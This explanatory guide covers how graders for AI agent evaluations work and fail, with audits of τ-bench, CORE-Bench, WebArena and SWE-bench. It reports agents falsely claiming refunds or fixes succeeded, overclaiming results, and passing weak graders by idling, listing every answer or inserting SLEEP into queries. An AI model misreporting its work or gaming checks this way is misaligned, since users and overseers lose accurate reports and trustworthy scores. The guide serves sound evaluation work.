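# Designing graders for AI agent evaluations

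## What a grader does and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's order database. The model picks an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next one. In an agent evaluation, an evaluator gives the agent a task, lets it work, and then uses a grader to judge how well it did.

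Developers use a grader's scores to choose between models and to check whether a change has made their product worse. Both uses assume that the grader is right. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten widely used benchmarks, which are public sets of tasks with their own graders. It found that seven had flaws in how they judged success and seven had flaws in the tasks themselves.

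### From task to grade

A task is one test with defined inputs and criteria for success, and a trial, or run, is one attempt by an agent at that task. The vocabulary comes from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Before a trial starts, a program called the evaluation harness builds a clean environment, such as a fresh copy of a shop's database, and gives the agent instructions and tools. During the trial, the harness records every message, tool call and result in a transcript. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. Graders then score some aspect of the trial using the transcript, the outcome or both, and the harness combines their scores across all the tasks.

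An agent evaluation tests a model together with the software around it. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) separates the model, which has no memory between calls and cannot act by itself, from the agent's own harness, the software that runs the loop and manages what the model sees at each step. In the paper's experiments on four scientific tasks, the information given to the agent affected results more than the model's size did. A grade therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up, including its instructions and time limit.

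Evaluators run several trials per task because the same agent can succeed once and fail the next time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran a software-repair benchmark ten times per agent and found that each agent's scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The scores varied no less when they set the model's random sampling to zero. In 42% of the set-ups that Wiedmann and colleagues tested, rerunning the identical set-up changed whether the agent finished at all. They needed about five runs of each set-up for a reliable comparison.

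### An $80 refund

Suppose a shop uses an agent for customer support. A customer writes that an order arrived damaged and asks for their $80 back. The agent has five tools.

| Tool | What it does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| find_order | Looks up an order | Nothing |
| verify_identity | Compares the customer's details with the account on file | Nothing |
| check_policy | Retrieves the shop's refund rules | Nothing |
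| process_refund | Pays money back | Adds a refund to the database |
| send_confirmation | Emails the customer | Adds a message to the outbox |

In the evaluation, the shop is simulated, and a second language model usually plays the customer. The task's author has filled the database so that this order qualifies for a refund under the shop's rules. The right outcome is therefore a database with one processed refund of $80 against this order and no other new refunds.

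At the end of a trial, the agent typically writes something like "I have refunded your $80." That message is part of the transcript, but the refund itself is a row in a database table, and the agent can write the message even if the row doesn't exist. process_refund may have returned an error because the payment service was down, or the agent may have read the policy, established that the customer was entitled to the money, and never called process_refund. Anthropic makes the same distinction with an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

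Mismatches of this kind are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 transcripts from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in which code compares the final database with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those the closing message falsely claimed success. One airline agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it. These 616 runs were about 6% of the total, so a grader that accepted those claims as proof of success and graded every other run correctly would have reported a pass rate of 89% when the true rate was 82%.

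The rate also depends heavily on the setting. Advani found false claims of success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently, which may discourage false claims. Advani calls this a hypothesis because only one domain had this feature. The share of failed runs with false claims also varied by model, from 13% to 79%.

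There is similar evidence outside customer service, from coding agents. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one conversation, an agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every command it was supposed to run. The agent had made the edit, as its records showed, but was wrong to claim that the edit had fixed the problem.

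An agent can wrongly report failure as well as success. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write code to control a robot, calls a report of success on a failed attempt an "overclaim" and a report of failure on a successful attempt an "underclaim". Three agents overclaimed on between 15% and 34% of their failed attempts.

The agent's closing message is therefore weak evidence about the outcome. The rest of the transcript is better evidence because it includes what the tools returned, so an error from process_refund would be visible there. The database is better still. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, maintains the τ-bench family of benchmarks. In the latest version, *𝜏³-Bench*, success depends on whether the agent made the correct updates to the simulated database, however convincing the conversation was.

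### Why an agent is harder to grade than an answer

A multiple-choice or free-text answer is a single response that a grader can compare with an answer key or a reference. An agent's work is spread over many steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If the customer in the refund example has two orders and the agent picks the wrong one, it may still check the policy, pay the refund and send the email correctly, but for the wrong order. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) lists failures that never arise with a single response, including missed tool calls, gradual drift from policy and poor recovery from errors.

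The environment also changes as the agent works. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Matter of TASTE* that correctness then depends on the cumulative effect of the whole interaction. If an agent correctly calls process_refund for $80 and then repeats the call, the second call is wrong, but a grader that looks only at the call can't distinguish it from the first.

Grading is also difficult because a task can have many acceptable routes. An agent can look up the order before or after reading the policy, and can ask the customer for an order number or find the order from an email address, and still issue the same correct refund. Keren and colleagues therefore treat any route as correct if it leads to the target state. This solves much of the problem, but they acknowledge that a single check on the final state ignores how efficient the agent was and how it treated the customer.

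Agents sometimes find solutions that a task's author did not anticipate. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, working on a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution. The grader marked the run as a failure. The airline may not have welcomed the loophole as much as the customer did, so much of the difficulty here lies in deciding what counts as success before any grader runs.

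Zhu and colleagues trace the difficulty to two features of agent benchmarks. First, the setup is complex, because the benchmark's author must supply a working environment and tools along with the question, and any of these can be faulty. Second, the result has no fixed format. It may be text, code or a changed file, so verifying it requires a method designed for the task.

### Three kinds of grader

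A deterministic grader is code that gives the same verdict on the same input. To check the refund, it could query the database and pass the run if it finds exactly one new refund, for $80, against the right order.

An LLM grader is a large language model instructed to score a trial. Many researchers call this approach LLM-as-a-judge. It can assess things that are hard to express in code, such as whether the agent explained the refund clearly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to check such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

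A human grader is a person who reads the transcript, inspects the outcome, or both. Human graders are slow and expensive, but their verdicts usually serve as the standard for automated graders.

One task can use several graders. In Anthropic's sketch of a refund evaluation, code checks that the refund has gone through and the support ticket is closed. An LLM grader assesses whether the agent showed empathy and based its answer on the policy it had retrieved. Other checks cover the tool calls and limit the conversation to ten turns. The evaluator decides whether a run must pass every grader or only reach a minimum combined score.

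### False passes and false fails

A grader can be wrong in two ways. The first is a false pass, in which the grader accepts a run that did not succeed. In the refund example, a grader that searches the agent's closing message for the word "refunded" would pass a run in which process_refund had failed and the customer received nothing. τ²-bench failed the runs in which Advani counted false claims because it compared databases, but a grader that relied on the agent's claims would have passed them.

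A false fail is a verdict that rejects a successful run. Suppose the grader checks for "$80.00" in the confirmation email, and the agent writes "80 dollars". The money has reached the customer, but the run fails because of the formatting. Similarly, the grader on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench and later 95%. Rigid grading explains only part of that difference, since Anthropic also fixed unclear tasks and moved the model to a less restrictive harness.

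False fails make an agent look less capable than it is, and they can send developers looking for a fault that isn't there. False passes hide faults, which customers then discover. A grader can make both errors, and its average score may still look plausible because they partly offset each other. Running more trials doesn't fix this, because a grader that searches for the wrong words will do so in every trial.

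### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues state what a sound evaluation requires as two equivalences, and from them they derive a checklist for benchmark developers:

- Task validity: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability that the task is meant to measure.
- Outcome validity: the verdict is positive if and only if the agent did the task.

Each condition is an "if and only if", so it can fail in two directions. Outcome validity fails when the grader passes an unsuccessful run (a false pass) or fails a successful one (a false fail). Task validity fails when a shortcut lets an agent succeed without the capability, or when a defect stops a capable agent from succeeding. For example, if the order in the refund task were missing from the database, no agent could refund it. An accurate grader would correctly fail every run, but the score would not measure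 the agents' capability. A pass indicates the capability only when both conditions hold.

The best-known failure comes from the original τ-bench, which includes requests the agent should refuse, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the ticket, reads the rules and declines, which leaves the database unchanged. The grader therefore passes any run on these tasks that changes nothing in the database. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned immediately without doing anything, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model when the benchmark appeared, had scored 35% on the airline tasks. The idle agent passed the same tasks every time it ran.

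Which condition this violates depends on what the task was. If the task was simply to leave the money where it is, the idle agent did it and the verdict is correct, but the task is flawed because it requires no knowledge of the rules. If the task was to tell the customer that the ticket is non-refundable, the idle agent did not do it, and the verdict is a false pass. Zhu and colleagues list the flaw under both headings. In either case, the task author can begin to fix it by writing down what counts as a successful refusal, for example that the agent looked up the ticket and gave the customer the correct reason.

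A grader can also stop being valid after its benchmark is published. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a desktop computer, and some of its graders look for particular elements on live web pages. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined it, the websites' layouts, addresses and functions had changed, and 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section no longer worked. The agent they tested on that section scored 28 percentage points too low.

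## Deterministic graders that check answers and final states

A deterministic grader compares an agent's result with the correct one, which the task's author recorded in advance. If the task was to find information, the result is the agent's answer. If the task was to change something, the result is the final state of the database or files. Programs that an agent writes need software tests instead. Anthropic recommends deterministic graders wherever possible because they are fast, cheap and easy to debug, but warns that they are brittle when a valid answer takes a form the author did not expect.

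### Comparing answers

Suppose a customer asks the support agent how much money they are owed, and the correct answer is $80. There are five common ways to compare the agent's answer with the correct one, and each can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

| Comparison | Passes an answer that | Wrongly rejects | Wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | is identical to "$80.00" | "$80" | a lucky guess of "$80.00" |
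| Normalised match | is identical once both strings lose their capitals, spaces and punctuation | "The refund is $80.00" | "$8,000" |
| Numeric tolerance | is a number within 1% of 80 | "eighty dollars", if the code reads only digits | "$79.50" |
| Substring match | contains "80" anywhere | "eighty dollars" | "$180"; "I can't refund the $80"; "$20, $40, $60 or $80" |
| List match (which items arrived damaged?) | contains both "mug" and "lamp" | "the lamp and the coffee cup" | "the mug, the lamp and the chair" |

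Normalising answers before comparing them is meant to remove differences that don't matter, but it can also remove ones that do. If the code deletes all punctuation, "$80.00" and "$8,000" both become "8000". A tolerance can also hide real errors. An error of 1% may be harmless in a scientific measurement, but a 1% tolerance would also accept a payment of $79.50 to a customer who is owed $80.

Whether a rejection is wrong also depends on the instructions. Zhu and colleagues count ignoring a format that the task specified as a true failure. If the task asks for a dollar sign and two decimals, an exact-match grader correctly rejects "$80". A grader wrongly rejects a correct answer when it requires a format that the task never mentions. Their example is a mathematics dataset whose grader expects every answer to begin with "Answer:".

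Substring matching is the most forgiving text comparison and the easiest to fool. The expected text can appear inside a longer number or in a refusal, and an agent that lists every possible answer will include the right one. Zhu and colleagues tested the listing strategy on τ-bench, where some tasks require the agent's reply to contain specific text, sometimes as short as "4". An agent that printed all the data passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Most of those passes were on tasks that an agent that does nothing also passes, so printing the data added only 2 percentage points in airline and 3.6 in retail.

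No method of comparing answers works if the recorded answer is wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a traveller wanted to cancel two reservations and know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent cancelled them, added $402 and $306, and correctly reported $708. Its final database matched the expected one, and it had made all five expected tool calls. The agent still failed because the grader required the reply to contain "1628", a total that included the flights the traveller had asked to cancel.

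### TimeWarp's matching rules

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses a more careful design. In this benchmark, agents look things up in an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six versions of its interface. Code grades 229 of the 231 goals with five functions: exact match, text the answer must include, text it must exclude, number match and list match. If a task uses several of these, the answer must pass them all.

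The functions apply the following rules:

- Before any comparison, the code converts accented letters, curly quotation marks and long dashes to plain ones, ignores capitals, collapses repeated spaces, and strips Markdown formatting and any punctuation at the edges of the answer.
- Included text must begin and end at a word boundary, so "10" doesn't match inside "100".
- Number match understands "57.7 million", "13th" and "thirteen", and requires exact equality unless the task sets a tolerance.
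- The author can list several acceptable answers or write a pattern that covers many phrasings.
- For a yes-or-no question, the code can read only the first sentence, so that a later explanation can't change the verdict.
- A malformed rule or a crash in the grader raises an error instead of recording a score of zero.

In the refund example, these rules would accept "eighty" as a number and reject "$180" as a match for "80". The code strips punctuation only at the edges, so it keeps the decimal point in "$80.00". Negation is harder to handle, because excluding the word "not" would fail a correct answer like "You'll get $80, not $100". Ishmam and Marino checked the whole dataset for correct answers that mention an excluded phrase to contrast it with the right one. Their general rules can't settle such cases, so each task needs its own exclusions.

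Much of the work therefore went into testing each task's rules. For each task, language-model agents drafted the rules, three correct answers in different styles, and three wrong answers that were nearly right. A second agent then tried to find answers that the rules would misjudge, and Ishmam and Marino reviewed the cases it flagged. An automated check required each task's rules to accept the recorded answer and the three correct examples, and to reject the three wrong ones and the recorded answers to other tasks. Testing against other tasks' answers catches rules so loose that they accept almost anything. The process also found five recorded answers that were wrong and two goals that were too subjective to check with code. An LLM grader now scores those two goals.

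The code agreed with an LLM grader on 99.87% of a set of runs. This is strong evidence that the code rarely fails a correct answer, but little evidence about how often it passes a wrong one. The runs came from an agent following plans refined by people, and the LLM grader had rejected only 11 of its 768 attempts, so the code had few chances to pass a wrong answer. The near-miss answers are a better test for false passes, though the agents that wrote them also wrote the rules.

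### Regrading CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench shows how much a numeric tolerance can matter. The agent reruns the code behind a published paper and answers questions about the results. Some results vary slightly from run to run, so the benchmark uses three runs of each paper's code to calculate a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall, and accepts any answer inside it. By the standard formula, that range is the mean of the three runs plus or minus about five standard deviations.

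The method is reasonable for noisy results but too strict when results don't vary. If all three runs give the same number, the standard deviation is zero and the range shrinks to a single point, so an answer that differs only in the last decimal places fails.

Correcting this fault helped raise Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 95%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 statement by the benchmark's maintainers, separates the causes. Moving the model from the maintainers' own harness, CORE-Agent, to Anthropic's Claude Code raised its score to 78% under the original grading. The maintainers then checked its failures by hand, marked eight answers as correct, and removed one task because a dataset it needed was no longer online. These corrections raised the score to 95%, so they account for about one-third of the total gain and the harness for about two-thirds.

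The split is approximate, because the grader may also have failed correct answers in the earlier run. The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a manually validated score only for the run with Claude Code. But *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that the harness mattered a great deal. In its tests on a repaired version of the benchmark, a later model, GPT-5.4, scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 95% with OpenAI's Codex CLI, under the same corrected grading.

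Nadgir and colleagues changed the grading code in four ways. It now allows a small tolerance at the edges of each range, accepts an unrounded result where the recorded answer is rounded, treats the text "True" and the logical value True as the same answer, and accepts more than one answer to six questions. One of those questions asks for the colour of a line that appears in two plots in different colours.

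The first of these changes, a numerical tolerance, is not enough to fix Anthropic's example, in which "96.12" was rejected because the recorded answer was "96.124991…". The tolerance is the default of a common numerical function, roughly one part in 100,000. That allows a difference of about 0.001 here, but the two numbers differ by 0.005. To accept "96.12", a grader can round the recorded value to as many decimals as the agent gave. It should also require a minimum number of decimals, or "96" would pass.

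The same audit also found that agents could pass without doing the work. Of the original 45 tasks, Nadgir and colleagues counted 7 with grading errors and 20 in which an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper. In one, the agent had to name the blue line in a plot. It could guess the name from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours, and an exact-match grader would accept the correct guess.

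These faults stayed hidden while agents were weak. The best agents scored around 20% when the benchmark appeared, and most runs failed before producing an answer that the grader could wrongly reject. If a grader rejects one correct answer in ten, an agent that truly succeeds 20% of the time loses 2 percentage points, while one that succeeds 95% of the time loses 9.5. The maintainers concluded that automated grading had worked well up to scores of about 80%, and that the remaining failures needed checking by hand.

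### Comparing final states

When a task requires changing the environment, the grader can check the environment instead of what the agent wrote. The usual method is to take snapshots of the database or files before and after the trial and compute the difference. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks on business software, sorts the difference into records that the agent added, deleted or updated. For each expected change, the task's author specifies the table, the required values and the number of matching records. The agent fails the task if it makes any other change.

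For the $80 refund, on an order numbered 1042, the check could look like this:

```
function grade_refund(before, after):
    changes = diff(before, after)    # rows added, deleted or edited, in every table

    refunds = rows added to "refunds"
    if count(refunds) != 1:               return FAIL
    if refunds[0].order_id != 1042:       return FAIL
    if refunds[0].amount_cents != 8000:   return FAIL
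    if refunds[0].status != "processed":  return FAIL

    emails = rows added to "outbox"
    if count(emails) > 1:                 return FAIL
    if any email has the wrong address:   return FAIL

    if changes contains anything besides refunds and emails:
        return FAIL
    return PASS
```

If process_refund returns an error, no new row appears and the run fails, whatever the agent tells the customer. A repeated call adds two rows and also fails. The code doesn't compare the refund's reference number or the time of payment, since these differ in every trial. It allows a confirmation email but doesn't require one, because the customer asked only for the money. It also doesn't check the email's text, so a run with a message promising $90 would pass unless the grader's author added one of the text comparisons above.

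The last condition catches damage elsewhere. Without it, an agent could pay the refund correctly, delete the customer's other orders and still pass. Zhu and colleagues found this weakness in OSWorld, which checks only the parts of the computer that a task is supposed to change. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses a stricter grader for 507 simulated business cases, including refunds. The grader compares the final database with a correct one field by field, and rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated records. *LegacyWorld* (2026), which tests agents on older desktop software, does the same for a dental practice's patient records.

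### When more than one end state is acceptable

Suppose order 1042 contained two damaged items, costing $50 and $30, and process_refund can refund either a whole order or a single item. One agent refunds the order. Another refunds the items separately, which leaves two rows that add up to $80. The shop's rules allow both methods and the customer gets the same money, but the check fails the second agent because it counts two refunds.

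The author could require only that the new refunds add up to $80. That would accept both agents, but it would also accept eighty refunds of $1 each. It is safer to list the acceptable results:

```
acceptable = [ [8000], [3000, 5000] ]
if sorted(amounts in refunds) not in acceptable:  return FAIL
```

The conditions on the order number and status would then apply to every new refund. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues require the recorded correct states to include every state that a successful run can reach. This is hard to satisfy in full because the task's author has to think of all those states. The flight-booking run in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy failed because it ended in a state that nobody had listed. Alternatively, the author can narrow the task, for example by adding a rule that the shop pays each refund as a single sum. The agent must be able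 to see that rule, or the check will penalise it for breaking an instruction it never received.

A state check can also test for a sign of success instead of success itself. In CVE-Bench, agents attack vulnerable web applications, and one kind of attack makes the database pause so that the attacker can learn its contents from the delay. The original grader searched the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP. An agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, whether or not the database paused. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw overstated performance by 32.5%.

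### Tasks in which nothing should change

State checks are weakest on tasks where the correct outcome is no change, because an agent that correctly refuses leaves the database in the same state as one that does nothing. For this reason, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

*Veritas* (2026), which generates and tests graders for agent tasks, examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 24 of them, all airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. The grader can also check for expected tool calls, but it doesn't score them on these tasks.

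A task author therefore needs a second source of evidence for refusals. If the refund in the example were outside the shop's time limit, the grader could require that the database stay unchanged, that the transcript include a call to check_policy, and that the reply give the time limit as the reason. An idle agent would meet only the first condition. An easy way to find tasks that lack the other two kinds of check is to run an idle agent on every task and see which ones it passes.

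The grading code can also corrupt the state it is supposed to inspect. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports a grader that reset the database, replayed the reference solution to find the correct state, and finished without restoring the agent's version. The first verdict could be right, but if the harness graded the same failed run again, the database check passed because the database now contained the reference solution's changes. Running the grader on a copy of the database avoids the problem.

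### WebArena's errors and their repair

WebArena, a benchmark of 812 browser tasks on sites modelled on real ones, such as a shop, a forum and a map, uses both text and state checks. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark that follows the same grading protocol, describes three text checks: an exact match, a substring match called "must include", and a "fuzzy match" in which a language model judges whether two answers mean the same thing. Other checks read the final web address or particular elements of the page. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on an agent that operates browsers and other software, counted 176 tasks that use the substring match and 45 that use the exact match.

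Zhu and colleagues report that WebArena overstated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. Their introduction cites the 5.2% figure and attributes it to string matching, but their detailed findings identify two causes. The substring match checks only whether the expected text appears in the answer, so an agent can pass by including a lot of irrelevant material. The language model behind the fuzzy match also makes mistakes, such as accepting empty replies where the expected answer was "N/A" and a journey time of 45 plus 8 minutes when the correct total was 63.

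WebArena's graders also reject good work. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) selected 165 of the tasks for a smaller version, WebArena-Lite, and corrected 39 of them. It replaced some exact matches with looser ones and fixed wrong reference answers, including the name of the customer with the fifth most orders. Even after those repairs, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed failed runs by hand and found enough wrongly rejected successes to raise scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The review covered only failed runs, so these figures don't account for any false passes, which would lower the scores.

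There are two ways to repair checks like these. The developers of Surfer 2 replaced string matching with five language-model graders that vote on each answer. Researchers at ServiceNow, a business-software company, instead removed both the language model and the substring match. In *WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025), they also audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected faulty checks.

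The largest change is to the form of the answer. In the released software for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the agent fills in a structured record instead of replying in free text. The record states whether the task was to retrieve, change or navigate to something, whether the attempt succeeded, and what data the agent found. Each value has its own field, so the grader can normalise it by type, such as date, price or web address, and count "Jan" and "January" as the same month. The grader compares the whole field, so a list of every possible answer no longer passes. If a task is impossible, the agent must also report a specific reason, such as "not found" or "permission denied", where the original benchmark expected a general "N/A".

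ServiceNow also changed the grader to check an agent's actions by reading a log of the traffic between the browser and the website. It previously looked for elements on a page, which can move when the site's design changes. With the log, evaluators can regrade an old run without restarting the websites. The log records that the server accepted a request, but not what the server then stored. For tasks that change data, El hattami and colleagues describe checking the website's stored state as well.

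Some runs that passed under the original grader fail under the new one. In ServiceNow's example, the agent is asked to retrieve data, but it opens the right page and never reports what is on it. The original grader passed the run because it checked only the page. The new grader fails it because the agent describes its task as navigation and returns no data.

The repairs reduced false fails by about 11% on the one baseline agent that El hattami and colleagues evaluated. The structured record adds a requirement unrelated to browsing, since an agent that finds the right answer but fills in the record incorrectly will fail. ServiceNow argues that this is now a minor problem because current models rarely have trouble producing the format.

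## Test suites as graders of code

When an agent's task is to write or repair a program, the grader is usually a set of software tests. A test is code that runs part of the program with chosen inputs and checks the result. The grader applies the agent's changes to the project, runs the tests, and passes the agent only if every test succeeds.

Tests grade code by running it, so they can accept two solutions that look nothing alike. Whether they do depends on how their author wrote them. Many benchmarks take their tests from open-source projects, where a developer wrote them to check one particular change.

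### Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it

SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern for grading agents' code with test suites. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each problem pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the pull request that resolved it (a developer's changes and the tests for them). The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the change. It doesn't see the tests or the developer's solution, which researchers call the gold patch.

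The grader then runs two sets of tests, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* calls FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. The PASS_TO_PASS tests are regression tests that pass before the fix and should still pass after it, so they check whether the agent has broken something else.

Suppose the shop in the refund example has a bug: calling process_refund twice for the same order pays the customer twice. A developer fixes it and adds this test:

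```
def test_no_double_refund():
    process_refund(order_id=1042, amount_cents=8000)
    process_refund(order_id=1042, amount_cents=8000)
    assert count_refunds(order_id=1042) == 1
```

The count is 2 on the original code, so the test fails. After the fix, the count is 1 and the test passes. A regression test might then refund two different orders and check that both customers get their money, which would catch a patch that blocks every refund after the first.

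The developer who writes such tests already has a solution and wants to confirm that it works. They know which functions it contains, and other people on the project will read the code before accepting it, so the tests don't have to anticipate every other solution. A benchmark uses the same tests to judge patches that the developer never saw. As Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, such tests can reject valid alternatives and accept incomplete ones. They can go wrong in three main ways:

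| Fault | What the test does in the refund example | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Imports `already_refunded`, a helper function that the developer happened to add | Rejects a correct fix that has no function of that name |
| Too wide | Also checks that process_refund refuses negative amounts, which the issue never mentioned | Rejects a correct fix for the double payment |
| Low coverage | Makes both calls within the same second | Accepts a patch that blocks repeats only for the first minute |

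### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI knew about overly specific tests by 2024, when it hired software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems. According to *Veritas*, the 93 developers flagged 61.1% of the problems for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the screening removed 68.3% of all the problems screened. OpenAI drew 500 of the remaining problems to form SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

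By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The results appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of them, which made those problems extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person:

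- 35.5% (49 problems) had tests that were too narrow and enforced details of one implementation.
- 18.8% (26 problems) had tests that were too wide and checked for functions that the description didn't mention.
- 5.1% (7 problems) had other faults.

One of the narrow cases comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. It includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a project. The issue was a request for these diagrams to show type hints, the labels programmers add to indicate, for example, that a value should be text. The developer's solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name, although that name doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent writes the same logic under another name, or adds it to an existing function, the import fails and Python stops before running any test in the file, so the agent fails even if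 its diagrams are correct.

A wide case involves `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy that finds the values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. In the reported issue, the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For instance, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 17*17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17. The fix is small, but the developer's pull request resolved three issues and also extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The benchmark's task description came from only the issue above, while its tests came from all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

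OpenAI chose the 138 problems because o3 had trouble with them, and unfair tests are one reason a model has trouble. The 59.4% rate of flawed problems therefore can't be applied to SWE-bench Verified as a whole or to the 362 problems outside the audit. The audit does establish a minimum, since 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500. That is higher than the research organisation Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate for the whole set, given in its *SWE-bench Verified*, although OpenAI and Epoch AI may not have counted the same things as errors.

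The selection also made false passes, where tests accept wrong code, hard to find. Such tests make a problem easier, so the affected problems would tend to be among those that o3 solved consistently, which OpenAI left out. The audit therefore provides strong evidence about false fails but very little about false passes.

Models may also have seen the gold patches during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it got the parameter from memory of a later version of the software. So a problem can have unfair tests even if a model solves it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

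### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

That recommendation lasted five months. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are longer and more realistic, but they are taken from the history of software projects in much the same way. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of those tasks.

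An automated filter examined each task's instructions, tests and attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, investigator agents built on OpenAI's Codex examined each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

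The faults were mainly of four kinds:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of an implementation that the prompt doesn't specify. OpenAI had called these "narrow" in February.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer. OpenAI had called this problem "wide" tests.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
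- Misleading prompts direct the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The new name for the second fault implies that the problem is in the prompt, while the old name implied that it was in the tests. It can be in either, because the fault is a mismatch between them. A benchmark's author can fix it by adding the missing requirement to the prompt or by deleting the test.

The engineers were more likely than the agents to call a task broken, and more likely to give it several labels. When the agent review assigned a kind of fault, the engineers' labels overlapped with it in 74% of cases. The largest difference was in low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark (roughly 69 tasks) and the agent review for 4.1% (roughly 30). OpenAI concludes that the agent review was conservative, finding the same broad problems but undercounting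 tasks with several of them.

The two reviews also started from different evidence. The agents could run the tests and search the whole project, so they could tell when a requirement missing from the prompt was obvious from the surrounding code. The engineers formed their first judgement from the prompt, the tests and the gold patch. Some of their additional findings may be requirements that a careful agent could have discovered. This explanation is weaker for low-coverage tests, where the reviewer has to notice something the tests don't check.

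The 30% estimate could also be too low. The 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag received no detailed review. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrong patch that passes weak tests isn't recorded as a failure.

An independent audit supports that suspicion. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported a review of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Anthropic's Claude. The most common fault was overly lenient tests. In one task, from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so an agent could pass without implementing the main feature.

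The post also describes a task whose tests are wrong. The software flipt has an operator that should return true when a value is not in a list. At the time of the original change, both the project's code and its tests had this backwards. The tests check the value 3 against a list of 5, 3.14159 and 4 and require the answer "false", so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

### Wrong code that passes

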